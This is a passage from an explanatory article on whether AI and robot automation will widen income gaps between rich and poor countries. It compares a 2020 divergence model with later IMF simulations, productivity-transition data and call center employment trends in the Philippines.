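- **Labor law.** India had approved four simpler labor codes, but in July 2024 the central and state governments had not yet put them fully into effect.
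- **Trade and business rules.** Lower trade barriers would expose firms to more competition, and less red tape would help them grow.
- **Investment and credit.** They favor continued public investment and want banks to direct more lending to productive firms.
- **Welfare that moves with people.** Ration cards that work anywhere in India let migrants collect subsidized food in the cities where they look for work.

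India was also subsidizing firms that met investment and employment targets. The government estimated that the subsidies could create up to 6 million jobs, but Alonso and MacDonald thought it was too early to judge and wanted them to be temporary. They did not estimate how many workers any of the reforms would move out of agriculture, so the growth figures do not measure the effect of any particular policy.

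## How the predicted divergence compares with later evidence

### Whether machines replace workers

The 2020 model predicts divergence only if firms can easily replace workers with robots. Alonso and colleagues roughly checked this condition by comparing manufacturing wages in 43 countries in 2010 with the number of industrial robots per factory worker. On average, a country with 1 percent higher wages had about 1.65 percent more robots per worker.

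In the model, that figure would equal σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and robots, if only wages affected how many robots a country used. But high-wage countries also tend to have reliable electricity, engineers who can maintain robots, and car factories that might use robots even if wages were lower. Robots may also raise wages by making factories more productive. Either effect could make the figure larger than the true elasticity. Alonso and his colleagues acknowledged such problems and wrote that a rigorous estimate was beyond the scope of the paper.

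Changes over time should give a cleaner comparison because permanent differences between countries drop out. The figure was about 3 when the economists excluded Greece, Iran and Argentina, where real wages fell sharply, possibly because of economic crises and sanctions. With all countries included, it was barely above 1, the value at which the divergence disappears. The result depends so much on these three countries that it only weakly supports the prediction.

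Even if the 2010 figure is correct, it implies a mild divergence. With σ at 1.65, the model's equations imply that long-run output rises by about 10 percent in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one. The ratio of their incomes rises from 15 to about 16, compared with 21 when σ is 3.

Alonso and colleagues had better support for a high σ in American data on computers and communications equipment. Using data from 1950 to 2013, the economists Eden and Gaggl estimated that the elasticity of substitution between this equipment and labor had risen from 2.5 to 3.3 since the late 1990s. AI software is closer to computers than to welding robots, but the data end long before modern chatbots and cover only one rich country.

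Newer evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reviews some of it. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. In August, Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was lagging behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because firms were hiring fewer of them. The researchers did not claim this proved that AI was the cause.

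Part of the difficulty is that a job consists of many tasks. AI may replace people completely in some of them, but the tasks that still need a person then limit how much a firm can produce. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, give this as a reason why very productive AI might add only modestly to growth. The 2020 model has no separate tasks, so its σ has to cover both how well AI does a task and how much the rest of the economy can use the result.

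### Divergence from exposure and preparedness

Economists seem to have cited the 2020 paper more often than they have tested or criticized it. *National Average is Over*, a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, quoted its abstract. A 2025 study of AI and Colombia's labor market by García-Suaza and others cites Alonso and colleagues. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, in the 2025 IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, cite the journal version for its finding that robots can widen the gap between countries. They make a similar prediction, but with a different mechanism.

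Their starting point is an assumed productivity gain from AI in a benchmark country. They scale it for every other region:

gain = benchmark gain × (P · E) / (P₀ · E₀) × access

P is preparedness, taken from an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. E is exposure, the share of workers in occupations that overlap most with what AI can do. P₀ and E₀ are the benchmark country's values. Access is 1 if a country can freely obtain AI chips, software and data, and 0.5 if restrictions halve its gain.

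Low-income countries score 0.35 on preparedness and the United States 0.77. This gap alone reduces their productivity gain to less than half that of the United States, and lower exposure reduces it further.

Cerutti and colleagues fed these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy. Economists disagree widely about the size of AI's effect, so they ran a low and a high case. These raise American productivity by 1.5 and 4.3 percent over ten years. With full access for everyone, output rises as follows:

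| Region | Preparedness | Output gain after 10 years, low case | Output gain after 10 years, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets, mainly Asia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
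| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gain in advanced economies could be "more than double" that in low-income countries. In the table, the American gain is exactly double that of low-income countries, and the gain of the other advanced economies is about 1.7 times as large as that of low-income countries. Both gains are more than double that of a residual group of mostly poor countries, which gains 2.2 percent in the high case. If export restrictions limited access to AI in emerging and low-income countries, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries.

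These are small changes compared with the existing gap. If Americans started out 15 times richer than people in low-income countries, they would be about 15.4 times richer after a decade in the high case.

Poor countries fell behind in the 2020 model because of their low wages, whereas the 2025 model assumes that they get a smaller productivity gain. The 2025 simulation can show how that gain affects trade, investment and prices, but it can't confirm that poor countries will benefit less. It also doesn't model AI replacing workers, so it doesn't test the 2020 model's first channel, in which robots help most where they already do much of the work.

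Cerutti and colleagues' results for capital flows and trade go against the other two channels in the 2020 model, in which rich countries draw in savings from poor ones and poor countries' exports become cheaper. They expect large productivity gains in American education and health care, which are hard to trade. The prices of these services would fall, and the dollar would lose value in real terms, particularly against the currencies of poorer countries. The weaker dollar would help American exports and slightly improve the current account, so the United States would need less money from abroad even though its firms would invest more.

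Cerutti and colleagues took their occupation ratings from an index published in 2021, before ChatGPT. They note that counting exposed workers may understate the benefits to manufacturing if AI improves robots. That could matter for China, whose low exposure in the model comes partly from its large manufacturing sector.

### Costly capital and slow catch-up

In their August 2026 paper on Asia, Che and colleagues focused on the timing of adoption. They used an overlapping generations model, in which younger people living mainly on wages share the economy with older people who have built up savings. Each country in the model is small and open, meaning it trades and borrows abroad without noticeably affecting the world economy.

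Well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI first and grow faster immediately. Developing economies adopt it later, and their growth slows at first because capital becomes more expensive. The cost of capital probably rises because the early adopters compete for the same savings.

This supports the second channel in the 2020 model, the flow of capital to rich countries, and makes it more realistic for countries that need to borrow. However, Che and colleagues describe the divergence as temporary but potentially long-lasting, whereas in the 2020 model it is permanent.

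The model has separate generations instead of the single household of 2020, so it also shows more clearly who gains within a country. AI shifts income from wages to capital, which favors older people with assets over younger workers. High-skilled workers also gain more than others because their skills complement the new technology, as in the 2020 version with two skill levels. The main findings do not include the third channel, in which falling export prices hurt the poor country.

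Like Alonso and colleagues, Che and colleagues recommend raising productivity and skills, which in their model also leads to earlier adoption. In another IMF paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) give an idea of how long this might take by studying how often countries moved closer to American productivity between 1960 and 2015. Their research is part of the same UK-funded program on low-income countries that supported the 2020 paper.

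They sorted countries into four groups by total factor productivity relative to the United States, using cutoffs from 1975, and counted 1,097 moves or stays over five-year periods. A country in the lowest group had an 88.6 percent chance of still being there five years later. If that chance never changes, the average time needed to leave is

5 years / (1 − 0.886) = 44 years

The same calculation gives 16 years for capital relative to output and 32 years for human capital, measured mainly by schooling. Poor countries have therefore found it easier to acquire machines and education than to become more productive with them.

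Schooling still helps to predict which countries leave the lowest productivity group. Countries below the median in human capital took an average of 79 years to leave, and those above it took 28. Imam and Temple warn that this doesn't prove schooling was the cause, since better-educated countries also tend to have better managers, infrastructure and governments.

None of these moves involved modern AI, and Imam and Temple deliberately left out job losses, the ownership of capital and its share of income, so their results don't test any of the three channels. The results do support the assumption behind all three, that poor countries stay less productive for a long time. They also make the 2020 advice look harder to follow, because a government can't count on raising productivity in time if its country has a 6 percent chance of moving up in any five-year period.

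### How AI could narrow the gap

The main argument for convergence is that AI makes expertise easier to get where experts are scarce. A clinic without a specialist has more to gain from an AI system's good medical advice than a hospital with twenty specialists. Imam and Temple describe a precedent from Kerala, India, where fishermen used mobile phones to find out which market would pay most before they landed their catch. The phones spread quickly because they solved a specific problem and needed little local research.

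Early research on generative AI also found larger productivity gains among less-skilled workers than among skilled ones, according to *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025). In a 2025 study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour, and the less experienced agents gained most.

These findings conflict with the 2020 version in which robots replace unskilled workers and help skilled ones. The third channel starts with a fall in demand for unskilled workers, which doesn't have to happen if AI mainly makes them better at their jobs.

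But the studies compare people who already work with computers, often in the same company. A new agent in Manila may catch up with an experienced colleague without the Philippines catching up with the United States. Many workers in poor countries are farmers or street vendors. Cerutti and colleagues cite estimates that only 26 percent of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with up to 60 percent in advanced economies.

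Higher productivity may not raise pay either. Barhoumi and colleagues describe research by Autor and Thompson on what happens when technology takes over the expert part of a job. Satellite navigation, for instance, let people drive taxis without memorizing the streets. More people could do the work, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. This could still help a poor country, because more of its workers would qualify for jobs that used to require years of training.

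Barhoumi and colleagues note that the price of using some leading AI models has fallen by more than 99 percent. This would not by itself refute the 2020 model, in which a cheaper robot has much the same effect as a more productive one. If robots replace workers easily, a price cut widens the gap, even when every country pays the same low price.

The stronger objection is that AI might raise total factor productivity in poor countries, which the 2020 model holds fixed. Better advice could, for example, help farmers choose seeds or help small firms keep accounts that banks will trust. Under the model's equations, productivity in the poor country would have to rise about 24 percent more than in the rich one to keep the income gap at 15 to 1 if σ is 3, or about 5 percent more if σ is 1.65.

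An extra 5 percent over several decades seems achievable, while 24 percent would require AI to remove many of the obstacles that kept productivity low in the past. Imam and Temple similarly say that AI would have to make it easier to learn, adapt and apply knowledge in the countries that are worst at it now.

### Call centers as a test

Call centers are a good place to look for early effects, because chatbots can do much of the work and companies in rich countries already outsource it to poorer ones. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that employment in the industry was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines since at least 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

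In the Philippines, however, call centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to figures from the industry's own association reported by The Straits Times. That is growth of almost 4 percent.

The predicted divergence and the Philippines' growth in 2025 can both be true if companies replace their most expensive workers first. In a hypothetical example, a call costs $6 with an American agent and $2 with a Filipino one. An AI system that handles the call for $4 threatens only the American's job, and the company may even send more of its difficult calls to Manila as it reorganizes the work. If the AI system's price falls to $1, the Filipino agent's job is at risk too. Growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen by 2030.

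AI may also help the Philippines compete. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings increased exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that lower language barriers also make labor easier to trade across borders.

The decline began in rich countries, which fits the 2020 idea that high wages encourage investment in machines. The growth in the Philippines fits less well with the third channel, in which rich countries use robots to make more of what they used to import. But the Philippines is a middle-income country, whereas Alonso and colleagues based the poor country in their model on low-income countries, few of which have large call center industries.

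Job totals also can't show how many people Philippine companies would have hired without AI, which might have been far more than 60,000. The industry has cut its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million, although Punongbayan thinks this is partly because the original target was too ambitious. Proposed American restrictions on foreign call centers may also be discouraging expansion.

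Revelio Labs offers a better comparison, between call center jobs and other office jobs in middle-income countries. The two grew in step until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since then, call center employment has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown in office hiring can't explain this, so AI is a plausible cause, but companies could also have moved or reorganized customer service for other reasons. The Philippine industry may be gaining business from competitors elsewhere.

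Pay is a closer test of the 2020 model than job numbers, because the model has no unemployment. Of the call center workers in middle-income countries who changed occupation, only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. These figures cover only people who left call center work, and some of them might have taken a pay cut even without AI. To test the model's mechanism directly, researchers would need to know how many calls AI handles for each human agent in high-wage and low-wage countries.
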